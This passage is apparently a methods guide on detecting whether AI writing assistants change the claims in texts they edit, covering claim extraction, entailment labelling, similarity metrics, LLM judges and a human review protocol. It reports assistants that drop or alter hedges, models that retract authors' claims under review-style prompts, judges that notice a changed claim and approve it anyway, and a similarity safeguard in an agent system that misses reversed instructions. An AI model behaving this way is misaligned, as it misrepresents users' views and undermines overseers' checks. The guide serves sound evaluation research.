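*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a richer graph and prompts a language model separately for each step. The model finds the main conclusion, then the components that support or attack it, then the components that support or attack those, and so on. Optional steps add undercuts, which are objections that a conclusion doesn't follow from a premise, even if the premise is true. For example, "the sprinkler ran overnight" undercuts the inference from a wet lawn to rain.

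Another optional step adds implicit premises, which an argument needs but leaves unstated. For example, the bus letter assumes but never says that a lane would make the bus more punctual. An evaluator comparing drafts should turn this step off or store its output separately, because the model might add different premises to the two versions and so create a difference that isn't in the texts themselves.

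### How well people and models agree

Researchers score argument miners against human labels, but people often disagree about those labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Three annotators reached 0.767 on a sample of 80 of the student essays, using a version of alpha that also accounts for unit boundaries. Agreement was lower in Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues (2020), *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German*, at 0.57 for components and 0.49 for relations.

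In *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026), twelve people annotated official Swiss voting brochures, which present the arguments for and against each proposal in separate sections. Even on such orderly texts, agreement between annotators (alpha) was only 0.548 for components and 0.623 for relations. Between 57% and 70% of the disagreements about components were over whether a unit was a claim or a premise. Such disagreements need not harm a comparison of drafts, since "Most mornings it's late" has the same content under either label. An evaluator should therefore not count a changed label as drift if the unit and its links are the same.

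Conrad and colleagues also tested two models on the brochures, which they had already segmented. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working from instructions alone, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.556 on components. SwissBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on other brochures from the collection, reached 0.859. Links were harder for both models. When the component label was right, GPT-5.4 identified both the correct relation and its target 43% of the time, and SwissBERT did so 49% of the time.

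Real texts aren't already divided into segments. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to copy out a text and insert tags around its claims and premises. It scored 0.893 on student essays, slightly above the 0.886 that Stab and Gurevych had estimated as the human ceiling, but only 0.56 on informal web text. Without this training, the small models in the study generally scored below 0.23.

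The 0.893 is somewhat inflated, because the scoring left out words where the model's copy no longer lined up with the original. When the team recovered most of these words, the score fell to about 0.85. The copy matched the original exactly for only 92% of words. Most of the errors were formatting failures, but the model also inserted, deleted and replaced some words. An extractor that alters words can itself create a changed claim, so an evaluator should use a simple search to check that every extracted passage occurs in the text.

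Larger models also struggle to find the units. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 0.597 on argument mining when given a few examples of each task. Without training, it scored only 0.212 on segmenting web discussions. This measure counts a unit as correct only if both boundaries match the human annotation, so a system can score badly while finding roughly the right passages.

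The same strictness partly explains why the system built by Pirozelli and colleagues did much better on textbook arguments than on student essays. On 42 short textbook arguments, it found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and correctly identified 81% of the links it was scored on. On the student essays, its F1 for links was 0.4 out of 100. Giving it the correct components raised this to 23, still well below the 56 of an earlier specialised system. The essays are also much longer, which probably made the links harder to find.

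The textbook result has another problem for checking an assistant's edits. When Pirozelli and colleagues compared components, they deliberately ignored differences in tense, voice and modal verbs because, in their view, these don't affect the argument. Changing "may" to "will" is one such difference, so their system could get a perfect score even if it lost every "may" in a text.

Newer models may do better. For now, an evaluator can use automatically extracted links to find passages worth reading, but a person should confirm any link before reporting that it changed.

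### Splitting a text into small claims

Claim decomposition avoids the problem of links by leaving them out. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as one that is indivisible, complete enough to avoid ambiguity, verifiable, and understandable without its context. Such claims suit fact-checkers, who can look for evidence on each one separately. Someone comparing drafts has a different purpose and needs to make some different choices.

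The first choice is how small the claims should be. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), existing methods produced averages ranging from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per short biography.

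The percentage of claims that changed depends on how finely the text is split into claims. In the bus letter, two of the four claims changed (50%). If an extractor splits claim 1 into "I ride the 14 bus" and "I have done so for nine years", the same edit changes two of five (40%). A sensible rule is to split only where a reader could accept one part and reject the other, and never to separate a qualification from the statement it limits. The evaluator should use the same method on both versions and report the number of claims as well as the percentage.

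Pronouns are also difficult, because the extractor has to work out what they refer to and may get it wrong. "Most mornings it's late", for example, doesn't identify what is late. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) had annotators resolve pronouns using only the preceding text, so that later information could not affect an earlier claim. When comparing drafts, the extractor should also process each version without access to the other. Otherwise, it may resolve an ambiguity in the writer's draft by copying the assistant's interpretation.

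Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built, puts inferred words in brackets, which makes them easy to check. It discards any sentence whose meaning it can't settle. That is reasonable in fact-checking but not here, because an assistant may have changed the content by settling an ambiguity. If a draft says "They should pay for it" and the assisted version says "Shop owners should pay for the lane", the evaluator needs to see both sentences.

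The most important choice is how to handle opinions and hedges. The instructions for *TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking system, turn "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into a fact about the critics' view, but exclude unattributed opinions such as "This is the best approach". Claimify also removes whatever it classifies as unverifiable. In the bus letter, such rules would keep claims 1 and 2, which are the same in both versions, and probably discard the proposal. They could remove most of the argument from an opinion column.

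An extractor can also keep all four claims but lose the drift by dropping their qualifiers. Without "for a year" and "for good", claim 3 becomes "The city should have a bus lane on Mill Street" in both versions, which hides the change from a trial to a permanent lane. Without "may", claim 4 of the draft becomes a firm prediction that shop owners will lose parking, which the rider never made. If the assistant had changed only "may lose some parking" to "will lose some parking", the trimmed claims would be identical and the evaluator would miss the change.

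One safeguard is to have the extractor copy the text's wording instead of paraphrasing it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this to stop the extractor from silently correcting a claim before anyone checks it. Another is to search for hedges in the text and confirm that each one also appears in the list of claims. An appendix to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable word list, with hedges such as "may", "perhaps" and "probably" and words of confidence such as "clearly" and "definitely". That list wouldn't catch a missing "for a year" or "some", so the evaluator needs to add words for time, quantity and frequency.

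### What claim extractors leave out and make up

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and three other extractors on answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote to a wide range of questions. All four extractors used GPT-4o. They measured how many of the extracted claims the source entailed, and how many of the source's verifiable details the claims covered.

| Extractor | Claims entailed by the source | Verifiable details covered |
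|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore produced the fewest unsupported claims but missed nearly half of the details, while DnD covered the most details and produced the most unsupported claims. Claimify seems to best balance covering details with avoiding unsupported claims, though its developers designed the test. A language model did the scoring, and its entailment judgments matched the researchers' on 75 of 80 sampled claims.

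An extractor could score well on this test and still lose qualifications. "The city should try a bus lane for a year" arguably entails "The city should try a bus lane", so an extractor that always drops the time limit could still do well on entailment. The coverage measure might also miss the omission, because it counts only verifiable details and the time limit is part of a recommendation. An evaluator working with opinion writing should count lost qualifications separately.

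Other studies found errors in names and wording. In *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), as few as 82.4% of names, dates and numbers survived decomposition, in one set-up on news text. Asking the model to repair its own list could introduce new faults while fixing old ones. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) describes a method that turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The same study suggests that the examples in a prompt influence the output more than the instructions do. An evaluator who wants the model to keep hedges should therefore include examples that keep them, as well as an instruction to do so.

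Human checking is slow but feasible for single texts. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, annotators corrected model-drafted claims, taking about 36 seconds per sentence and another 48 to resolve disagreements. At that rate, a forty-sentence column would take about 56 minutes per version.

Even a perfect list of claims omits how the claims are related. Tran and colleagues' checker flags any claim that contains an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because", and splits it there. "The bus is late because the road is jammed" and "The road is jammed because the bus is late" produce the same two claims, although cause and effect are reversed. Splitting at "if" is worse because the checker could extract a claim the writer never asserted, such as "The lane is permanent" from "Shops will suffer if the lane is permanent".

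A practical compromise is to use the flat list but keep conditional statements whole and record each explicit reason as a separate claim. "The bus is late because the road is jammed" then yields three claims: the bus is late, the road is jammed, and the jam causes the delay. This preserves the links the writer spelled out without relying on a model to infer the rest. It still misses links that a text only implies, such as the step from the late bus to the proposed lane.

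### Whether argument miners work on unfamiliar texts

Most evaluators will want to use a miner on texts unlike those in its training data. Feger and colleagues tested how well this works for the simplest part of the task, telling argumentative sentences from others. They trained four models on each of 17 English datasets and tested them on all the others. Models trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.79 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5. When the datasets differed, 97% of the results fell below that average and 62% fell below 0.65.

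To find out what the models had learned, the team deleted about half of each sentence, including function words, punctuation and connectives such as "because" and "therefore". Arguments should be much harder to recognise without these, yet the average score of the three standard models across all pairs of datasets fell by no more than 0.02. This suggests that the models relied largely on topic words. The score of the fourth model, which was trained to recognise argument components across topics, fell from 0.61 to 0.56.

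Models can also use phrasing as a shortcut. One dataset labels sentences as arguments if they contain markers such as "so", "if" and "but". Models scored 0.96 on it when trained on it, but at most 0.57 when trained on the other sixteen datasets. Some of the failures to transfer also reflect real differences in what each dataset counts as an argument.

All four were small models of a type older than today's LLMs, so larger models may transfer better. Training on several datasets at once also helped somewhat. But in *ArgBench*, every open LLM the team trained was worse at segmenting web discussions after training on the other tasks than after training on that task. An evaluator should hand-label a few texts of the relevant kind and test the miner on them before relying on published scores.

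For a comparison of two drafts, dependence on phrasing is probably more dangerous than dependence on topic. Both versions of the bus letter are about the same bus, so a bias towards transport words would affect them about equally. But van Nuenen found that assistants often cut causal connectives. A miner that recognises premises by the word "because" may report that a reason has vanished when the assistant has only replaced "because" with a full stop. Such false drift will be most common in the texts whose style the assistant changed most.

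### Testing the extractor on a repeat and a paraphrase

An evaluator can measure this error by running the extractor on texts whose content has not changed, starting with two runs on the same draft. Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation between runs of their system, and suggested generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent. This is risky for checking drift, because the most coherent graph may repair a flaw in the writer's argument. Settings that make the model's output nearly deterministic reduce the variation, but the extractor may still treat slightly different wording differently.

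The second test therefore uses a harmless paraphrase, one that changes the style but not the claims. For the bus letter it might be:

> I have ridden the 14 bus for nine years. It is late most mornings. I think the city should try a bus lane on Mill Street for one year, although shop owners may lose some parking.

The extractor should find the same four claims in the paraphrase as in the draft. The paraphrase should change the kinds of features the assistant changes, such as contractions and connectives, or it will test the wrong weakness.

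Automatic paraphrases need checking. *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures* (Chistova, 2024) paraphrases the Argumentative Microtexts by machine-translating their Russian versions back into English. One original says "Those who study later decide this early on, anyway." The paraphrase says that "the question of further training must be decided in advance", which turns an observation into a requirement. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) accepts paraphrases that leave the correct answer to a reasoning problem unchanged, even if their meaning differs slightly. Detecting drift requires a stricter standard, so a person should confirm that the paraphrase permits and rules out the same situations as the draft.

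Chistova's results also show how sensitive some tools are to wording. A parser that maps how the parts of a text relate to one another produced the same structure for only 4% of the English pairs. An argument parser's average scores hardly changed, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. For this reason, *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) counts changed predictions instead of changes in accuracy. Even the most robust model in that study changed its answer on nearly 8% of paraphrased examples.

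For a claim extractor, the equivalent is to match up the claims in two lists and calculate:

disagreement = claims without a counterpart / all claims in both lists

Suppose the extractor finds 20 claims in each run, so each comparison involves 40. Comparing two runs on the draft leaves 2 claims unmatched (5%). Comparing the draft with a paraphrase leaves 6 (15%), and comparing it with the assisted version leaves 8 (20%). Reporting 20% drift would be misleading, because rewording the draft without changing its claims produced 15%. Subtracting 15% from 20% doesn't show which of the 8 differences are real changes in content, so someone has to read them. Several paraphrases are better than one because they show how much the error varies.

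An extractor can pass both tests by being too crude. If it drops every "may" and every time limit, its lists will be very stable but will miss the changes the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator should also run it on a copy of the draft with one known change, such as "may" replaced by "will", and check that the change appears in the list.

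## Comparing two versions claim by claim

An evaluator who has a list of claims from each version can match the claims, check whether each one follows from the other version, and record whether and how the assistant changed it.

### Matching and labelling the claims

The bus letter is easy to match because its four claims come in the same order in both versions. Longer texts are harder. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, found that merging sentences was the most common operation in four of its five collections, ahead of copying them unchanged. An assistant might turn the rider's first two sentences into "In nine years on the 14 bus, I've found it late most mornings." A program that pairs each sentence with exactly one other would leave one of the rider's claims unmatched and report it as dropped. The evaluator should therefore let one sentence match several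 claims, and should call a claim missing only after searching the whole other version.

Embeddings work well for matching. They place "may lose some parking" close to "will lose some parking", so the evaluator finds the pair. NewsEdits, a system that aligns sentences across document versions in this way, has a reported F1 of 0.95. But *GVD* (2026), a paper on managing document versions, points out that such an alignment can't express that one sentence contradicts or narrows another.

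Testing for entailment can detect changed content. For each matched pair of claims, the evaluator considers whether someone who accepts the assisted version must also accept the source claim, and whether someone who accepts the source draft must also accept the assisted claim.

| Assisted version entails the source claim | Source draft entails the assisted claim | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
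| Yes | Yes | Kept | "Most mornings it's late" becomes "It is late most mornings" |
| Yes | No | Strengthened | "may lose some parking" becomes "will lose some parking" |
| No | Yes | Weakened | "Most mornings it's late" becomes "Some mornings it's late" |
| No | No, and the assisted claim denies the source claim | Reversed | "Most mornings it's late" becomes "Most mornings it's on time" |

A source claim with no counterpart is dropped, and an assisted claim with no counterpart is added.

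These labels resemble the relations of natural logic, a way of reasoning directly with ordinary sentences. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning defined seven relations, which *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (2014) lists with examples. "Couch" and "sofa" are equivalent, "turtle" entails "reptile", and "able" and "unable" are negations of each other. In other pairs, neither word entails the other. "Turtle" and "warthog" exclude each other without being opposites, and "turtle" and "pet" are independent. When two matched claims are related in either of these ways, the evaluator can record one as dropped and the other as added, but should keep them side by side so a reviewer sees that one replaced the other.

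The evaluator has to test the whole claim, because the same edit can strengthen one sentence and weaken another. Deleting "customer" from "Shops will lose customer parking" weakens the claim, since the shops might now lose only staff parking. Deleting it from "Shops won't lose customer parking" strengthens the claim, because it now rules out losing staff parking too. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, as *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) illustrates with the example of sports and table tennis.

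In the bus letter, the assistant kept claims 1 and 2. It changed claim 3 from a one-year trial to a permanent lane. Neither version entails the other, because someone could want the trial but not the permanent lane, or want the permanent lane and think a trial is a waste of time. In claim 4, the assistant changed "may lose some parking" to "will hardly notice", and again neither version entails the other. The record therefore lists two claims as kept, two as dropped and two as added.

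Some evaluators would call claim 3 strengthened, because a permanent lane is a bigger commitment for the city than a trial. This is reasonable, but it relies on a looser test than entailment. Evaluators should decide which test to use before labelling any claims, since the choice affects the scores.

### Preservation and support

Two scores summarise the labels:

preservation = source claims that the assisted version entails / all source claims

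support = assisted claims that the source draft entails / all assisted claims

Preservation and support are recall and precision, measured in claims. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses the same two measures to judge how well a system adds new information to a document. In the bus letter, preservation and support are both 2 out of 4. If the evaluator counted claim 3 as strengthened, preservation would rise to 3 out of 4.

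Strengthening and weakening a claim affect different scores. Suppose the assistant had only changed "may lose some parking" to "will lose some parking". Preservation would be 4 out of 4, because the stronger claim still entails the original, but support would be 3 out of 4. If it had only changed "most mornings" to "some mornings", preservation would be 3 out of 4 and support 4 out of 4. The F1 of the two scores is 0.86 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the assistant overstated or understated the rider's case.

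Even together, the two scores don't show which claims changed. Suppose another assistant left the rider's proposal and the parking clause alone but changed the opening to "My daughter has ridden the 14 bus for nine years. Most evenings it's late." Preservation and support would again be 2 out of 4. But this letter supports the rider's own request with false evidence, whereas the original assistant's letter requests something the rider never proposed. The scores can also hide a change in a long text, since reversing only the conclusion of a column with 40 claims leaves both at 97.5%. An evaluator should therefore report the changed claims alongside any score.

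Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, tracked claims this way in 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. A language model listed the original authors' claims, then checked rewrites by twelve models and labelled each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9% of the claims. No other model retracted more than 1%.

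What the prompt asked for strongly affected how often models weakened claims. In a further experiment, six models weakened or limited 3–11% of claims when the prompt asked only for polishing, and 14–33% under three of the four prompts that mentioned review. When GPT-6-astra and two other GPT models wrote a critical review of a paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response, they retracted 11–25% of the original claims. In one revision, "this network has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

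The tracker's labels need checking, though. Two PhD students read the full papers and examined 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's rewrites, 46 of which the tracker had marked as retracted. Both students called the change a retraction in only 18 cases. They also agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted, mostly because the original claims overstated or contradicted the papers' results.

### Why similarity scores miss changed claims

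Approving an edit whenever the two versions have similar enough wording would take less work, but it could miss a changed claim, which may differ by only one word, and reject a faithful paraphrase, which may change every word.

Word overlap can be misleading about whether a claim has changed. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in either. "Shop owners may lose some parking" and "Shop owners will lose some parking" share five of seven words, for an overlap of 0.71. "Retailers could end up with fewer places for cars" is much closer in meaning to the first sentence than the second is, but its overlap with the first is 0 because they share no words. The figures are similar in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), where sentences that reversed an instruction had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original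 and faithful restatements averaged about 0.06.

Embeddings are less literal, but one small word still has to compete with everything else in the text. Most systems compare two embeddings u and v by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the score depends mainly on topic and can miss the difference between "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white." In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

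Frias also tested a safeguard in a working AI agent system. The safeguard compared rewritten instructions with the originals and was meant to raise an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, because they all scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, well within the range of the harmful edits. The safeguard did especially badly when "must" became "should". On a separately written set of examples, its AUC for these edits was 0.125, so it usually gave the weakened instruction a higher similarity score than a faithful rewrite.

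Embeddings carry some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models told them apart with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, but real edits don't come with matched overlap. Using a model trained to recognise entailment instead didn't solve the problem either. It scored 0.83 on the first set of examples but 0.53, close to chance, on the separately written ones. All these sets were small collections of short instructions labelled by one annotator, so the exact figures may not hold for essays or columns.

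Evidence from medicine supports this. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise clinical documents or rewrite them for patients. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, was around 82% in every set-up, but the share of retained medical findings that kept their original level of certainty varied from 34% to 63%. BERTScore is therefore of little use for finding such changes.

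### An audit with planted changes

An LLM judge can consider a claim's meaning directly, but an evaluator needs to know how many changes the judge misses. Kaliutau measured this by planting a known change in each of 80 English passages from a public dataset. Forty edits changed a modal verb ("may" to "will"), 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 changed precision ("roughly" to "exactly").

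Each change appeared under three conditions. In the bare condition, the change was the only difference from the source. In the rewrite condition, Google's Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. The checklist condition used the same rewrites, but its prompt included instructions for the judge to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, statement of possibility or necessity, frequency, scope and causal claim. The prompt also listed a change in certainty as grounds for rejection, even if the topic and gist matched.

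In every condition, the judge received the source and three candidates: the altered passage, the source with only a heading added, and a passage that plainly contradicted the source. It had to decide which candidates preserved the source's meaning and give a short reason. The table shows how often four judges approved the altered passage, which should always have failed.

| Judge | Bare edit | Broader rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
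|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages with a verdict in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised the false approval rate by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge rejected a rewrite after approving the same edit on its own. The checklist then lowered the rate by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

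A judge can notice a change and approve it anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted edit changed "often" to "always". When this was the only change, DeepSeek rejected it because it altered the claim. When the rest of the passage was reworded too, DeepSeek approved the rewrite, calling the edit a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that didn't affect the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and also found a second change, in the scope of the last claim. DeepSeek seems to have applied a looser standard when the whole passage was reworded, and the checklist made the standard explicit.

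Kaliutau's results are strong evidence that an evaluator can't assume a judge will catch a changed commitment, but they have several limits. One annotator chose the edits and aimed for clear cases, so a judge may miss more of the subtle changes that assistants make in practice. One model wrote all the rewrites, and the edits might be easier or harder to catch in another model's rewrites. Each judge gave only one response per passage and condition.

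Of the 960 planned judgments, 36 were missing. All eight comparisons kept the same direction under every possible way of filling in the missing judgments, so missing data can't account for the effect. But only three of the eight met the standards for completeness and control results that Kaliutau had set in advance.

More seriously, the rewrites often changed more than the planted word. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible extra shift in meaning in 20 of them. These changes gave the judges more reasons to reject the passages, so they don't explain why approvals rose. But they make the checklist result harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite for an extra change and missed the planted one. In another reviewed passage, the sentence after a planted "always" mentioned an exception, which made approval easier to defend.

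The audit also doesn't measure how often the checklist rejects valid paraphrases. The only acceptable candidates were copies of the source with a heading, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have got a perfect score. GLM's results hint slightly at excessive strictness, since it accepted 74 of 78 of these copies alongside the broader rewrites but only 69 of 77 once it had the checklist. Anyone who uses the checklist should test it on good paraphrases as well as planted errors.

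### How often assistants lose qualifications

Planted edits measure what a checker misses, but not how often assistants make such changes. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied this with 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased or rewrote the sentences. Another model, not told which version was the original, then judged which expressed more certainty. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, because LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first.

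When the models paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they rewrote it for a newspaper, the figure reached 75% for one model. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of news versions written by people, although those writers may have had other information and aims. The changes were less common in radiology, at 12.5% to 38.3%. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

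Explicitly telling the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced changes in paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1% on average. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an assistant has kept a writer's hedges just because the prompt told it to.

These percentages include slight differences, which people often disagree about. The study's 129 annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.25. The judge's ratings correlated better with the human consensus (0.47) than an average annotator's did (0.34), so the judge is at least as good as one person. But one person's rating is weak evidence about any single pair. When Belem and colleagues matched claims across whole research abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of them. They have not yet validated this version against human judgments.

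Du and colleagues separated changed findings from missing ones. They labelled 9,184 medical findings in 1,200 documents by how certain the writer was, as in "possible pneumonia". Without special instructions, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of these findings. Of the findings they mentioned, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty and 38% to 45% became definite statements. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only about 11% of the original findings at their original level of certainty when rewriting for patients.

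Summaries have to leave things out, so missing findings aren't necessarily errors, but a summary can be short without turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share with the right level of certainty to at most 63%. Some of the apparent losses may come from mislabelled sources, since a human check found only 82% of the automatic labels correct. About a third of the labels marked plain negations such as "no evidence of", so the results aren't only about hedges.

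Kaliutau cites another 2026 study, *Epistemic erosion* by Nnamdi and colleagues, as evidence that model summaries and rewrites can change how certain claims sound in clinical, legal and scientific text, so the problem doesn't seem specific to one field.

The wording of the request also affects whether a model keeps hedges. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a small test in which two models were asked to make cautious paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions overstated the evidence. With a safeguard that tied the revision to the evidence, 60–63% still did. The result is preliminary because the test used invented paragraphs and counted missing hedges and words such as "significantly". But it is consistent with Liao and colleagues' finding that requests for simple polishing changed few claims, since making a paragraph "compelling" can involve more than polishing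 it.

Researchers sometimes confuse style with content in their instructions to models. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in AI peer review, told a model to use fewer hedges without changing the strength or scope of the claims. The model can do this when a sentence hedges twice, as in "may perhaps", but removing "may" when it is the only hedge strengthens the claim.

Removing the source of a claim can strengthen it as much as removing "may". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites earlier work by Kwon on AI systems that condense conversations into stored notes. In 55% of notes based on hearsay, the system lost the information about how well established the claim was, compared with 7% of notes based on business email. An evaluator should treat "a neighbour told me the lane is permanent" and "the lane is permanent" as different claims.

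### When harmless rewording lowers the score

Checkers can also raise false alarms. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic metrics that score how well a source document supports a summary. They had GPT-4o alter summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that should have left them equally accurate. For example, it replaced words with synonyms, simplified sentences, and substituted equivalent negations, such as "not illegal" for "legal".

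All six metrics changed their scores in response to at least some of these edits. UniEval did poorly on equivalent negations in all three collections. MiniCheck was among the most stable metrics but also did poorly on these negations, especially in legal texts. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased legal summaries. Some of the lower scores may reflect real errors by GPT-4o, since nobody checked its work by hand, although an automatic entailment check was meant to catch them.

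The scores also depended on how much of the source a metric was given. Most of the metrics can't process a long document at once, so the team retrieved the source sentences closest to each summary sentence. AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries was 0.36 with those sentences alone, but 0.64 when two neighbouring sentences on each side were included. An evaluator comparing drafts should therefore give the checker some context, or it may report that the draft doesn't support a claim when the support is one sentence away.

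These metrics correspond only to the support score, because they measure whether the source supports the summary, not whether the summary covers the source. An assisted version could omit half the writer's claims and still score well, so the metrics can't replace the two-way test.

### A protocol for reviewing sentence pairs

The evidence favours using models to find suspicious pairs and people to decide what changed. In Kaliutau's audit, GLM and Qwen caught almost every planted change when nothing else in the passage differed. This suggests that a judge should compare one pair of sentences at a time instead of approving a whole rewritten passage, though the audit didn't test that arrangement. A workable procedure for a single text is:

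1. Match the claims in the two versions, and put the complete sentences side by side with the sentence before and after each. The reviewer should see the writer's words instead of an extractor's summary, which may have lost a qualifier.
2. Have an LLM judge label each pair as kept, strengthened, weakened, reversed or replaced, and list dropped and added claims separately. The prompt should include the checklist, with time limits and attributions added, and require the judge to quote the words that changed. It should also tell the judge to report a change even if it seems minor.
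3. Repeat the check with a model from another developer that doesn't see the first model's verdicts. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), which needed edits that changed only the presentation of research papers, used two checkers in this way. Its instructions rejected any edit that added, removed or changed a hedge or intensifier.
4. Give a human reviewer every pair that either model flagged, every dropped or added claim, and a random sample of the pairs that both models passed. The reviewer should label each pair before seeing the models' labels.
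5. Have the reviewer describe a situation that one version permits and the other rules out. If there is no such situation, the claim is kept, however different the wording. If two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the situation instead of arguing about how certain a sentence sounds.
6. Read both versions from start to finish, since some changes don't show up in any single claim.

The reviewer's sheet for the two changed sentences in the bus letter might look like this. A proposal is neither true nor false, so the situation in the first row describes what would satisfy it.

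| Source draft | Assisted version | Situation that separates them | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I think the city should try a bus lane on Mill Street for a year | I think the city should put a bus lane on Mill Street for good | The city runs the lane for a year and then removes it, which satisfies only the draft's proposal | Replaced (one dropped, one added) |
| though shop owners may lose some parking | though shop owners will hardly notice | Shop owners lose parking and complain to the city, which only the draft permits | Replaced (one dropped, one added) |

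The random sample in step 4 shows roughly how much the models miss. If a reviewer reads 60 pairs that both models passed and finds no changes, the true share of changed claims among such pairs is probably below 5%. By a standard approximation, when no changes are found, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is 3 divided by the number of pairs read. A short letter has too few pairs for this, so its reviewer should read all of them.

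Before relying on the models for many texts, the evaluator should test them, like the extractor, on planted changes and faithful paraphrases from the same kind of writing. The planted changes should appear both alone and inside broader rewrites. The evaluator should report the share of planted changes the models miss and the share of faithful paraphrases they reject, alongside preservation and support.

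Finally, the evaluator should show the writer the pairs with changed claims, without the scores, and ask whether they requested each change, whether they noticed it before the text went out, and whether they accept it now. Only the first two answers help determine whether the change was drift.

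## Finding a consistent tilt across many edited texts

An evaluator can check every text claim by claim, approve almost every edit, and still miss that the edits favour one side. Suppose hundreds of people use the same assistant to write letters to a local paper about the Mill Street bus lane. The assistant changes a supporter's "I think the lane would help" to "The lane would help", and a shop owner's "The lane will cost me customers" to "The lane could cost me customers". Either edit is easy to excuse, and reviewers might disagree about whether the first one changes anything, but both help the case for the lane. If the assistant treats most letters this way, readers will think that supporters are surer, and opponents less sure, than they are.

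Human editors lean in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out, whereas a single model brings the same habits to every letter it edits. The resulting bias may also grow as people read and respond to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, simulated this on a real Twitter network and found that average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the average bias from a single round of edits. This result depends on the assumption that people move towards the opinions they read, and nobody has yet observed such growth outside a simulation.

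### Scoring stance before and after the edit

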